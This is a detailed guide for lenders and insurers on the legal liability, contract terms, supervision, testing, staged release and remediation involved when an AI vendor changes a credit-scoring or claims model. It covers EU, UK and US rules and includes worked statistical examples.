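The Act's grace period for older systems applies to each type and model, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), so a lender that buys an unchanged older product in 2028 would probably get one that is still exempt. The vendor could then have no duties as a provider, and the lender would have to obtain by contract the information that a provider must otherwise supply.

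### How a lender can become the provider

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deploying firm can take on the provider's duties in three ways. The first two, as activeMind.legal's *Article 25* reproduces them, are putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market and substantially modifying one. A bank that relabels a vendor's scoring engine as its own falls under the first, although the two companies can agree that the vendor will keep the obligations. A lender that refits the vendor's score to its own customers and adds new data could fall under the second.

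The third way is to change a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, and this is the easiest to do by accident. Suppose a lender buys a general-purpose assistant to summarise loan files. An underwriter adds an instruction to rate each applicant's creditworthiness from one to ten, and colleagues start using the ratings. The lender has turned a summarising tool into a credit-scoring system. Once the duties apply, the lender will be the provider of that system, with no risk assessment, technical documentation or test results.

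The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system. It must cooperate with the firm that has taken its place and supply the information and technical access that the firm can reasonably expect. But it doesn't have to hand over documentation if it clearly said that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A lender should check the supplier's terms for this restriction before letting staff write their own instructions.

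The Act also has rules for companies that provide general-purpose models, and these can apply to a company that trains a language model further. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a company can become the provider of a new model if it modifies an existing one using more than a third of the computing used to train the original. An insurer that trains a large model further on 50,000 old claims won't come close to that threshold.

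### Customers' claims against the vendor

Under the GDPR, a person who suffers damage from a breach can claim compensation from any company responsible for it. A credit agency that decides how to produce its own scores, as SCHUFA did, is responsible for those scores. A software vendor that processes data on a lender's instructions is liable only if it breaches a processor's duties or departs from those instructions, for example by training its next model on applicants' bank statements without permission. If the vendor followed the instructions but its update made the scores worse, an applicant's claim would usually be against the lender alone. Where both companies are responsible, the applicant can recover the whole amount from either, and the one that pays can reclaim a share from the other.

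In the US, Regulation B defines a creditor as someone who, in the ordinary course of business, regularly participates in credit decisions, including by setting the terms. A company can therefore be a creditor without lending the money. The official commentary includes, for example, a potential buyer of the loan that influences the decision by indicating whether it will buy.

A vendor that decides which applicants qualify, sets the interest rate and arranges for investors to buy the loans is more likely to be a creditor than one that runs the lender's application website and applies cut-offs that the lender chose. A vendor that only sells a score and knows nothing about how lenders use it is the least likely of the three. A vendor that regularly refers applicants to lenders is a creditor, but only under the rules against discrimination and against discouraging applications.

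Two companies can be creditors on the same loan. Regulation B protects a company from liability for another creditor's violation if, before becoming involved in the loan, the company neither knew nor had reasonable notice of the practice that caused the violation. A vendor that designed the practice would struggle to rely on this protection.

Federal consumer finance law also bans unfair, deceptive and abusive practices by a lender's "service providers", which include companies that help design or operate a loan product. The CFPB can enforce that ban against a vendor, but a borrower can't sue under it.

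A tenant-screening case, *Louis v. SafeRent*, raised a similar question. Renters in Massachusetts alleged that SafeRent's scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants who paid with housing vouchers. SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions. In 2023 a federal judge let the housing discrimination claims against SafeRent proceed, and in 2024 the company settled for about $2.3 million and accepted limits on scoring applicants with vouchers. The case arose under housing law and ended without a trial, so it is only limited evidence of how a court would treat a credit score.

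### Why the new product liability rules don't cover a refused loan

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect that a later update introduces. An injured person doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. Even so, the directive may not help someone whose loan application fails because of a bad update.

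The directive compensates only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. It covers lost money when the loss results from one of these harms, such as the wages of someone who can't work after an injury. According to its preamble, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves. Under the directive, a product is defective when it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, and a refused loan is not a safety failure in that sense.

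If an update stops a smart valve from shutting off the water when the pipe bursts, the policyholder can claim against the manufacturer for the damaged kitchen. If an update to the insurer's claims software leads the insurer to reject his valid claim, he loses the same amount but has no claim under the directive, though he can still rely on his insurance contract.

The insurer can't use the directive against its vendor either, since only individuals can claim. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Claims outside the directive therefore depend on national law and the contract.

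### Direct oversight of the largest suppliers

UK and EU regulators can now supervise some of the companies on which finance depends. The UK's critical third parties regime applies to suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026 (Mondaq, *HM Treasury Makes First Designations Under UK CTP Regime*). They covered Amazon Web Services EMEA, Google Cloud EMEA, Microsoft Ireland Operations and Oracle Corporation UK (International Adviser, *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*). In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

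According to Regulation Tomorrow, MPs on the Treasury Committee had asked the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. The nine designated companies include big cloud companies that sell access to AI models, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* reports that oversight covers only the services that the authorities consider systemic, and that the government expects to designate few companies.

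The regime is also about resilience. A designated supplier must manage risks to its critical services and tell the firms that rely on it about major incidents. A cloud company could meet those duties while an updated model on its servers wrongly refused thousands of loans, because the service would still be running. According to CMS, the Mills Review recommended that the FCA seek powers over AI beyond this regime in the long term, including under competition and digital markets law.

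In the EU, DORA lets the three European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and markets designate critical technology providers. Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 providers, including the large cloud companies but no company whose main business is developing AI models. The authorities can demand information, inspect premises and make recommendations. A provider that refuses to cooperate can face daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The recommendations don't bind the provider, but if it ignores them, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order financial firms to stop using the service.

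The European Commission's AI Office may matter more for the AI itself. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the office now has sole responsibility for supervising certain AI systems built on general-purpose models, with powers to investigate and inspect, but it doesn't handle individual cases in which an applicant is refused.

US state insurance regulators are considering supervising vendors directly. Their national association, the NAIC, set up a task force on third-party data and models in 2024, and by late 2025 the task force was consulting on a framework under which vendors would register with state regulators. The framework would bind vendors only in states that adopt it. Until then, regulators deal with vendors through insurers, and the NAIC's AI bulletin encourages insurers to negotiate contracts that give them audit rights and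 require vendors to cooperate with regulators' inquiries.

### Ten clauses, and what a small firm can get

A small credit union that buys directly from a large AI developer usually accepts the published terms. The last column of this table shows what those terms typically provide. Specialist vendors of lending or claims software often agree to more.

| Clause | What it prevents | What a small firm usually gets from a large developer |
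|---|---|---|
| Definition of a change | The supplier deciding alone that an update was too small to mention | Dated model names. Filters and serving software stay at the developer's discretion |
| Notice | Learning about a change from customers' complaints | The developer's published minimum, sent to the account holder |
| Test access | Accepting a new version blind | Often good, since the new model is usually on sale before the old one retires |
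| Right to defer | A forced move before tests are complete | A delay until the retirement date and no longer |
| Version history | Being unable to say which model handled a file | Public release notes and, on many services, a model name with each answer, which the firm must save |
| Audit and information | Relying on the supplier's word | A published description of the model, security reports and perhaps a certificate |
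| Subcontractors | A different company reading customers' files | A list of companies that handle personal data, with notice of additions |
| Incident notice | Weeks of faulty output before anyone tells the firm | A public status page and notice of personal data breaches |
| Exit | Losing records, or having no replacement | Freedom to leave, but little help in doing so |
| Indemnity | Paying the whole cost of the supplier's mistake | Some cover for copyright claims, and little or none for wrong answers |

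A small firm's main bargaining power is its choice of supplier, which it has only before it signs. Regulation can also help. DORA requires EU financial firms to have certain terms in their technology contracts, so the large cloud companies publish standard DORA clauses that a small insurer can adopt without negotiating.

The vendor's terms also bind the customer. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibited automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including credit and insurance. A UK lender that uses a language model to refuse applicants automatically might comply with data protection law but still breach its supplier's terms. It could then lose the service and any indemnity that depends on complying with those terms.

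### Defining a change and giving notice

Vendors prefer to promise notice of "material" changes and to decide what counts as material. The deploying firm should want a definition based on results. For example, a lender and its vendor could agree on a test set of 2,000 past applications with the names removed. The vendor would run them through every new version before release, and the update would count as material if more than 20 decisions changed. Counting both new refusals and new approvals would catch an update that changes who gets credit but leaves the approval rate the same.

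Testing on a fixed set of old files can't catch everything, particularly after the applicants have changed. The clause should therefore name events that count regardless of the test result: retraining the model, adding a data source, editing the standing instructions, switching to another developer's model, and adding an AI feature to a product that had none.

A guide in Solicitors Journal recommends that contracts include a minimum notice period before a new version, a separate copy of the system where the firm can repeat its tests, and a right to postpone the switch if the risk is unacceptable. A lender needs all three, because ninety days' notice is of little use if it can't test the new version until the last week, and without a right to postpone, it would have to switch even if the new version failed its tests.

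The developer's notice period limits how much time the vendor can give the lender. If the developer gives 60 days' notice that it will retire a model and the vendor spends 35 of them adapting its product, the lender has at most 25 days for tests. To give the lender six weeks, the vendor would need to have a second model ready or choose a developer that gives longer notice. A lender should ask which of these the vendor does.

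Security repairs need an exception. The FSB's June draft warns that AI may speed up the discovery of software flaws, which would require faster and more frequent patches. The vendor could install an urgent patch at once, tell the lender within a day and run the 2,000 files afterwards. The contract should limit this exception to security flaws and make the vendor explain each use, because otherwise the vendor could bypass the usual rule by classifying any update as urgent.

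### Records, audits and subcontractors

The version history should list every version with its dates, and the vendor's log should show which version handled each customer. How long the vendor keeps these records matters as much as how detailed they are. Regulation B requires lenders to keep application records for 25 months, but an applicant generally has five years to sue. Under the AI Act, a lender must keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. If the contract adopts the shortest of these periods, a lender sued in the fourth year could have no evidence of what the model did. Solicitors Journal suggests that the vendor also keep decision logs for a set period after the contract ends.

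Few vendors will let a customer inspect their code, and most customers would learn little from it. The same guide suggests asking for validation summaries, monitoring results and an account of how the vendor supervises and updates its AI. A lender might ask how the last two versions of the score performed for self-employed applicants. For firms too small to send their own auditor, the FSB's draft mentions pooled audits, which several customers share.

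Certificates are easier to get. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, requires an outside audit. It gives some assurance that the vendor has a process for approving updates, but it doesn't show whether the June version of a model treats self-employed applicants worse than the May version did.

Under European data protection law, a vendor that processes personal data on a firm's behalf needs the firm's permission to use subcontractors, so even small firms get this protection with little negotiation. If the firm has given general permission, the vendor must still tell it about any addition or replacement and allow time to object. When an insurer's vendor moves from one AI company to another, a short email about "sub-processors" may be the first sign that a different model will read the claims. That email should go to someone who understands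 the claims process as well as to the privacy officer. The insurer gets no such notice when the vendor moves between two models from the same developer, so the contract has to require it separately.

Incident clauses usually follow data breach law, so they often don't cover a model that gets worse. Solicitors Journal proposes that vendors also report significant model failures and cases where wrong AI output has reached their work for the client. Such a clause should cover incidents like Anthropic's serving faults in 2025, which degraded some answers for weeks. The vendor's deadline must also be short enough for the firm to meet its own reporting duties. Under DORA, a firm must notify its supervisor of a major technology incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, or sooner if it classifies the incident earlier.

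### Planning the exit

In an FCA example from October, a firm built a product around a single AI model and had to redesign the product when the developer retired the model, according to the National Law Review. The FCA criticised firms that had no viable alternative or exit plan, and contrasted them with a firm that had designed its AI service not to depend on one provider.

To be able to switch, the firm has to keep testing a second model that it may never use, and instructions written for one model may work badly with another. Going back to manual work may be a good exit plan for an adviser who uses AI to tidy up meeting notes, but not for an insurer that uses it to sort 5,000 claims a week.

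A firm that leaves a vendor needs its customers' data and the other items Solicitors Journal lists, which are the instructions given to the model, the workflow settings, the test cases and the documents that explain how the process worked. If the vendor owns these other items, the insurer has to rebuild two years of adjustments from memory. The contract should let the insurer take them in a format that other software can read. A small firm on a developer's standard terms is better placed here than in most negotiations, because it usually writes its own instructions and can save copies as it goes.

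### When the vendor won't say

Practice 12, the last in the FSB's June draft, covers AI from outside suppliers. It asks firms to investigate a supplier before choosing it, secure the contract terms they need to oversee it, and plan for its failure. The draft also asks firms to use what suppliers already publish, such as model cards, which describe a model's data, intended uses and known limitations. It acknowledges that these documents are generally not written for finance. A model card may therefore not explain how a bank can use the model safely.

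The FCA found firms that relied on their vendors' assurances without testing or challenging them, according to the National Law Review. Such a test can be small. Suppose a vendor tells an insurer that only 2% of its claim summaries omit an important fact. Experienced handlers at the insurer compare 200 summaries with the original files and find 12 with such omissions. If the vendor's figure held for this insurer's claims, the handlers would expect to find about four, and would find 12 or more in only about one in a thousand such tests. The vendor may have reported its own results honestly, but its test files might have been tidier than real claims.

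If a vendor won't provide enough information, the FSB's draft calls for compensating controls, which are extra safeguards that make up for what the firm can't find out. It suggests more testing before launch, starting with less important uses, and closer human oversight, at least for a time. That oversight could mean stricter approval, more monitoring, or comparing the results with another source. Warranties and indemnities can help too. The draft describes these controls as second best. If none of them reduces the risk to a level the firm accepts, the firm may decide not to use the product.

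For the kitchen claim, the insurer could try the summaries on closed files, then use them only for small claims, and require handlers to open the original documents before rejecting anything. Such controls can use up much of the benefit. A tool that saves ten minutes on each of 2,000 claims a month frees 333 hours, but only 100 remain if handlers spend seven minutes per claim checking the originals because the vendor won't explain its tests. A more expensive tool from a vendor that does explain them could easily be the better purchase.

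In the draft's case study, some large international banks put AI they buy through the same controls as AI they build, with extra steps where they can see less of how it works. They ask suppliers for standard disclosures and decide how to handle any gaps in them. They also read vendors' release notes to find new AI features that nobody has approved. A credit union could do this too. According to Lewis Silkin, the practices the FCA commended include getting sight of significant changes to suppliers' models.

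### What an indemnity pays for

An indemnity is one party's promise to cover certain losses of the other. Vendors that build on the most advanced AI models work under developers' terms that often exclude liability for wrong output, as Solicitors Journal points out, so they hesitate to promise their own customers more. The guide advises financial firms to ask for those terms, and to refuse a contract that protects them less than the developer's terms protect the vendor.

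Suppose a credit union with a net worth of $20 million pays a vendor $120,000 a year for a scoring product that also produces the reasons listed in the credit union's adverse action notices. An update in May changes the score but not the part of the software that picks the reasons. Over two months, the credit union sends 900 refused applicants letters that give the wrong main reason, and they sue as a group.

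Say the case costs the credit union $400,000. Punitive damages are $200,000, the most a group can win from a lender of this size because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act limits them to 1% of net worth. Lawyers cost $130,000, and reviewing the files and sending corrected letters costs $70,000. If the contract limits the vendor's liability to a year's fees, the credit union recovers $120,000 and bears the other $280,000. With an unlimited indemnity that covers all these costs, it might recover everything, provided the vendor doesn't dispute the claim and still has the money.

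Either way, the applicants sue the credit union, its examiners will ask why nobody compared the letters with the new score, and its staff have to reopen 900 files. The indemnity also doesn't help it use the defence for inadvertent errors. An applicant who spent the summer paying off the wrong debt doesn't get that time back when the vendor pays the credit union.

An indemnity can even make such an error more likely if managers check less because they believe the vendor will pay for everything. The UK limits how far a firm can pass on the cost of a penalty. FCA rules prohibit firms from insuring against the regulator's fines and from paying a fine it has imposed on one of their managers.

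## Testing, approving and reversing a new model version

An indemnity pays out only after an update has harmed someone, so a firm has more to gain from catching the fault before release. Banks call this work model risk management, which includes keeping an inventory of the models a firm relies on and testing, approving and monitoring them. US supervisors rewrote much of their guidance on it in 2026, mostly to reduce what they expect of firms.

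### What supervisors expect of bought models

From 2011 the main US guidance on model risk management was a Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with joint guidance. The Federal Reserve issued this guidance with a covering letter, *SR 26-2* (2026), and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13.

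The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* applies the same principles to models a bank buys as to those it builds, even though the bank may never see a vendor's code, data or method. Sound practice includes understanding the model's design, the data behind it and its performance. The bank, or an outsider it hires, should validate the model and keep comparing its outputs with actual outcomes.

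This guidance is not enforceable in itself. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that non-compliance alone won't lead to supervisory criticism, although the agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and agents, so it covers a credit score that a large bank buys from a vendor but not a generative AI assistant that drafts the bank's advice letters.

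The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents, "in the near future". In June the request was still planned, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and the agencies do not appear to have published it by early December. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC did ask for comments on a narrower subject, its examinations of banks' IT.

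On 4 November the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework to help its examiners assess generative AI and AI agents. The framework creates no new requirements for banks. Its most important point for bought models, highlighted in Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), is that validating a system once may not be enough if model updates, prompts or third parties can change its behaviour.

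State examiners got their own discretionary framework for supervising AI in September, with supplements on vendor and model risk for nonbank lenders, according to the National Law Review's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework for State Examiners* (2026). PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* warns that a lender that tells examiners it uses no AI may still have to produce its software inventory and records of recent platform changes, because a vendor may have added AI in a routine update.

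The 2023 guidance on third parties may also be replaced. The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026) describes a proposal, open for comment until 16 November, that would let a bank accept some remaining risk where it has few alternatives to a supplier. This would help a credit union with only one realistic choice of vendor, though its duties to applicants would stay the same.

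In the UK, the PRA's *SS1/23* (2023) sets out five principles for model risk. They apply to banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. They do not apply to credit unions or insurers. The principles cover vendor models, and KPMG (2023) notes that a bank needs documentation detailed enough to validate them.

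Even firms that like SS1/23 doubt that traditional validation will work for generative AI. Several participants in the Bank of England's 2025 roundtables said it was no longer tenable to trace how the most complex models turn inputs into outputs. A firm can compare a new version's outputs with the old one's without knowing how either works, so a small credit union can do it as well as a large bank.

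### Recording and rating the change

The work starts with a record of what the firm is running now, made before any notice of a change arrives. For the lender in the earlier example, the record would list the version of the score, its data sources, the two cut-offs and the software that picks the reasons given in refusal letters, with the date each took effect. For a language model, it would also list the standing instructions and settings.

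If the vendor won't give version numbers, the lender can detect changes itself by inventing 100 applicants and sending them through the live system every night. A scoring model normally gives the same file the same score each time, so a single different score means something in the chain has changed. The test costs almost nothing. It won't reveal a change at the credit bureau, because the invented files carry their own credit data, and it works less well for generated text, which may vary from run to run anyway.

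The next job is to decide how much testing the change deserves. The OCC (2026) suggests rating AI by the consequences of failure, not by technical sophistication: a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. In its examples, real-time credit decisions are in the top tier and AI-assisted underwriting is in the one below, according to The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). A firm could rate changes in the same way:

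| Change | Rating | Tests before release | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool for internal meeting notes moves to a newer model | Low | Staff try it on 20 meetings | Team manager |
| A new model writes claim summaries, and handlers still open the documents | Medium | Handlers compare 300 summaries with closed files | Head of claims |
| The vendor retrains a score that refuses applicants automatically | High | All the steps below | A named senior manager, after independent review |

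Giving an agent new permissions needs a rating too, even if the model stays the same.

Small changes can add up. If a vendor refits its score monthly and each refit changes the outcome for 1.5% of applicants, no single refit will reach a 2% threshold for a full test. After a year, the lender could be deciding differently on up to 18% of applicants, though the real figure would be lower because some outcomes would flip back. KPMG notes that the PRA expects banks to assess the sum of such recalibrations over a sufficiently long period. The simplest way to do this is to compare each new version with both the one it replaces and the last one the lender fully tested.

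### Replaying past cases

A shadow run tests a new model version on live or past cases without affecting customers. Before accepting the retrained score, the lender runs last month's 10,000 applications through the old and new versions and finds the 1,100 new refusals and 400 new approvals described earlier.

The lender replays the saved inputs through the old version as a control. The old version should reproduce the logged scores exactly. If it doesn't, the saved inputs are incomplete or the "old" version has already changed. The inputs have to be the ones the model received when it produced those scores, because fetching fresh credit reports would mix changes in the model with changes in people's finances.

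Totals don't show who the 1,500 people are, so experienced underwriters should read some of the files. The lender could take 100 from the swap set, hide which version made which decision, and ask two senior underwriters which outcome they would choose. If they prefer the old version's decision in 70 files, the new version probably has a problem, whatever its overall accuracy. A 55 to 45 split could easily be chance.

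### How many cases are enough

If the lender can replay only 2,000 applications and 300 of them change outcome, the estimated swap rate is 15%. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of 0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 2,000, or about 1.6 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 13.4% and 16.6%. With 500 applications, the margin doubles to 3.1 points. Scoring takes little compute, so a lender should normally replay every application it has. Sampling matters more where the vendor limits test access or people have to read the results.

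The advice firm has to read the new model's results. Its advisers check 300 draft letters, and every one includes the warning about possible losses. As with the earlier check of 300 automatic decisions, the firm can be about 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 1%. If it sends 5,000 letters a year, nearly 50 clients could still not get the warning. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, it would need to check about 3,000 letters and find the warning in all of them.

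The mix of cases matters as much as the number. If only 15 of the 300 test clients need their money within two years, 15 clean letters are consistent with a failure rate of up to 18% for clients like the saver with the house deposit. The firm should test a much higher share of difficult cases than it sees in practice and report their results separately. It should also run each difficult case several times, since a single run will usually miss a fault that appears in one run out of ten.

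A second language model can grade letters in bulk. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) lists this method among those in the OCC's framework. The grader also makes mistakes. If a check against advisers' judgements shows that it misses a third of the faulty letters, then 3,000 letters without a flag support an upper limit of about 0.15% on the share of faulty letters, rather than 0.1%.

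### Comparing groups

The lender's applicants include 8,000 people from one ethnic group and 2,000 from another. The shadow run gives these approvals:

| | Applicants | Old version approves | New version approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 8,000 | 5,120 (64%) | 4,640 (58%) |
| Smaller group | 2,000 | 1,080 (54%) | 860 (43%) |
| Smaller group's rate divided by larger group's | | 0.84 | 0.74 |

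Approvals fell by six percentage points in the larger group and eleven in the smaller one. This lowered the ratio of the smaller group's approval rate to the larger group's to below 0.8, a level that many US lenders treat as a warning. The 2,000-case sample measured the swap rate well but would have been too small to show whether the true ratio was below 0.8. With 1,600 people from one group and 400 from the other, a measured ratio of 0.74 could reflect a true ratio between 0.66 and 0.84. With all 10,000 applications, the range narrows to between 0.70 and 0.78.

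Regulation B generally stops US lenders from asking applicants about race except for mortgages, so to compare groups they estimate it from surnames and addresses. Errors in those estimates can make any gap look larger or smaller than it is.

### What the 0.8 screen means in law

The figure comes from 1978 federal employment guidelines. Under this "four-fifths rule", agencies generally treat a hiring rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The rule is not in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act or Regulation B, and lenders borrowed it because it is easy to calculate. EU and UK discrimination law have no such threshold for credit either.

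A ratio of 0.74 doesn't prove that the lender is breaking the law. Where courts accept disparate impact claims, the lender can answer a statistical gap by arguing that the model serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default. The claimant can then argue that a less discriminatory model would meet that need equally well.

A ratio above 0.8 does not clear a lender either. The old version passed at 0.84, although its ten-point gap was far too large to be chance in a sample of this size. The result also depends on whether the lender compares approval rates or refusal rates. If it approves 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.92, but the second group is five times as likely to be refused.

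Some lenders hesitate to make the comparison because a plaintiff could ask for the results. Regulation B protects certain voluntary self-tests from disclosure, but only if they create information that isn't in the lender's records. Replaying past applications uses existing records, so lenders often have their lawyers commission the analysis in the hope that legal privilege will cover it. Not testing is also risky, as Earnest's settlement with Massachusetts showed.

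### Who would have repaid?

Last month's borrowers haven't had time to default, so the lender needs older cases to judge whether the new version is more accurate. Suppose the lender tests it on loans made two years ago and finds 900 that the new version would refuse. Of these, 99 (11%) defaulted, compared with 5% of the loans that both versions would approve. If a repaid loan earns $200 and a default costs $2,000, lending loses money once more than about 9% of borrowers default. Refusing all 900 would have saved the lender about $38,000.

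However, 240 of those borrowers belong to the smaller group, and only 17 of them (about 7%) defaulted. Refusing them would have cost the lender about $10,600 in profit. The new version seems to estimate the larger group's risk correctly but overestimate the smaller group's. With so few defaults, the true rate could be anywhere from 4.5% to 11%, so this isn't conclusive, but it weakens any argument that the wider gap is a business necessity.

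The lender can't make the same check on people whom only the new version would approve, because it never lent to them. It could buy anonymised credit bureau data showing how similar people repaid other lenders, or have underwriters review these applicants for the first few months. It should also ask which loans the vendor used to train the new version. If the 900 were among them, the model was trained on their outcomes and will perform better on them than on new borrowers.

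### Checking the reasons and briefing the reviewers

A refusal letter can become wrong even for someone both versions refuse, so the lender needs to test letters for all 4,500 people the new version refuses, not only the 1,100 in the swap set.

One test is to take 200 of those refusals and change one factor at a time. If a letter gives card balances as the main reason, the lender replaces the applicant's balances with the typical figure for people who only just passed and reruns the score. If the letter is right, this should lower her estimated risk more than the same kind of change to any other factor. If 30 of the 200 letters fail, about 675 people a month would receive the wrong main reason, and the lender shouldn't release the score until the vendor has corrected the software that picks the reasons. Factors that move together, such as the number of cards and the total balance, can make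 the result ambiguous, so a person should read the letters that fail.

Underwriters need a briefing before the first live case, because some of what they learned about the old score no longer holds. They would probably learn more from twenty files in the swap set, with both versions' scores and the eventual outcome where the lender knows it, than from the vendor's release notes. The lender also has to find a fifth reviewer for the longer queue and restart its planted-error tests, since the earlier results measured how well reviewers caught the old version's mistakes.

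### Accept, adjust, restrict or refuse

The lender shouldn't accept this version as it stands. Loosening the cut-off until total approvals return to 6,200 could still leave a gap between the groups. For example, if this approved 5,200 people in the larger group and 1,000 in the smaller, the approval rates would be 65% and 50%, a ratio of 0.77. In the US, the lender can't set an easier cut-off for the smaller group alone, because that would treat applicants differently by race.

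It is better to find the input that causes the gap and adjust the model there. The vendor might discover that the new version penalises people who have moved house recently, and that removing this input barely affects accuracy. If the refitted score approves 60% of one group and 50% of the other, the ratio is 0.83 and the lender can repeat the other tests. A small credit union can ask its vendor for this work but may not get it.

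The lender could restrict the new version instead, for example by sending an applicant to an underwriter whenever the two versions disagree and the new one would decline the applicant. That adds up to 1,100 files a month, or about 367 hours of work, so the lender would need roughly three more reviewers. Both this restriction and refusing the update altogether work only while the old version is still running. If the old version retires in 60 days, the lender has 60 days to find another vendor or prepare a simpler scorecard.

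One named person should decide whether to approve the new version and sign the decision. The Federal Reserve's guidance uses the term "effective challenge" for critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get things changed. A head of lending who has promised the board more loans may have the standing but not the independence. In a small firm where everyone reports to the same person, an outside reviewer may be the only independent one.

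The approval should state the version it covers, the test results, any problems the approver accepted and why, and a review date. The approval lapses when the vendor changes the model.

Sometimes the vendor switches off the old version before the firm has finished testing the new one. The guidance allows a bank to use a model before validation is complete if there is an urgent business need. The bank should then tell the people who rely on the model about its limitations and either restrict its use or watch it more closely. The lender could, for example, use the new score only for approvals and send every proposed refusal to a person until the tests are done, even if applicants have to wait.

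### Releasing in stages and going back

A shadow run uses old applications and doesn't test the connections between the new version and the live system. So the lender first uses the new version on a random tenth of applications, about 1,000 in the first month, then on half, and then on all of them. If something goes wrong in the first stage, it affects a tenth as many people as it would in a full release.

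In the shadow run, the refitted score refused 42% of past applications, so it should refuse about 42% of live ones. Among 1,000 applications, chance would rarely move the rate by more than three percentage points. The lender might set its rollback trigger at a five-point difference in either direction and record it before the release. Last month's live refusal rate would be a less useful baseline, since the lender already knows the new version refuses more people.

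Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that monitoring may need to cover infrequent events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. Because averages can hide rare faults, some triggers should respond to a single event, such as one letter that quotes an interest rate the lender doesn't offer.

To reverse an update, the lender has to restore the whole old version, including its cut-offs and the software that picks the reasons. If it restores the old score but keeps the reason software fitted to the new one, its letters will give the wrong reasons again. The lender should rehearse the whole procedure with the vendor once before release and time it. It also has to reopen decisions made while the new version was in use, since restoring the old one doesn't help applicants it has already refused.

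Many vendors run one version of a model for all their clients, so an individual lender can't return to an earlier one. Instead, it would use the fallback described earlier, either a tested scorecard or a pause in new lending. The lender should specify which when it sets the rollback trigger.

### A change found two months late

Now suppose the lender did none of this. The vendor retrained its score without notice, and the lender finds out two months and 20,000 applications later, when an underwriter asks why so many people with good payment records were refused. At the same rates as before, the lender has refused 2,200 people it would have approved using the old version, and approved 800 it would have refused.

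The lender should first stop automatic refusals and suspend the routine deletion of logs. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) also recommends that banks be able to suspend an AI system, preserve its prompts and activity logs, and reverse unauthorised actions. The lender should also ask the vendor in writing to keep the old version available, because the lender can't identify the 3,000 people without it.

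To find them, it runs all 20,000 applications through the old version and compares the results. For each application it needs:

- every input as the model received it, including the credit report and bank data from that day;
- the version that answered, the score and the cut-offs in force;
- any decision an underwriter made, and the documents behind it;
- the reasons given and the letter actually sent.

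The application form and final decision aren't enough to re-check a past credit decision. The lender also needs the credit report it used at the time, because a new one would show the applicant's current finances, perhaps including a loan she took elsewhere because this lender refused her. Keeping so much personal data has drawbacks, particularly in Europe, where a firm may hold it only as long as it needs it. The period in which customers can challenge a decision is a reasonable guide to how long that is.

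If the vendor has retired the old version, the lender can't run the comparison. It could build an imitation from earlier files, which show how the old version assessed each applicant. An imitation that matched the old version on 95% of decisions would be wrong about 1,000 of the 20,000, which is a lot when the lender is looking for 3,000 people. The lender could still use it to review the likeliest cases first. Otherwise the lender must reopen all 9,000 refusals, which would take 3,000 hours at 20 minutes each. Reopening only the 2,200 would take about 733 hours.

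The new version may have been right about some of those 2,200, so the lender shouldn't approve them all. An underwriter should decide each case from scratch, under the lender's normal policy and without seeing either score first. Some applicants will no longer want the loan, and some will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. A $10,000 loan over three years costs about $700 more in interest at 16% than at 12%, which gives a starting point for compensation. The lender shouldn't ask anyone to apply again, because a new application may leave another search on their credit record.

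For the 800 new approvals, underwriters need to check instead whether the borrowers can afford the repayments, since most already have the money. They can start with anyone who has already paid late and offer a lower monthly payment over a longer term. The lender should be slow to take credit away. For EU consumer loans, the Consumer Credit Directive generally forbids a lender to cancel the agreement because its own assessment was faulty, and in the US, cutting one customer's credit limit can require another adverse action notice.

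Both versions would have refused another 6,800 people, but their letters may give the wrong reasons if the software that produced them still followed the old score. Regulation B requires a lender that discovers an error in a notice to correct it as soon as possible. A vague apology to all 6,800 wouldn't do that, because each person needs the reasons that the version in use actually produced.

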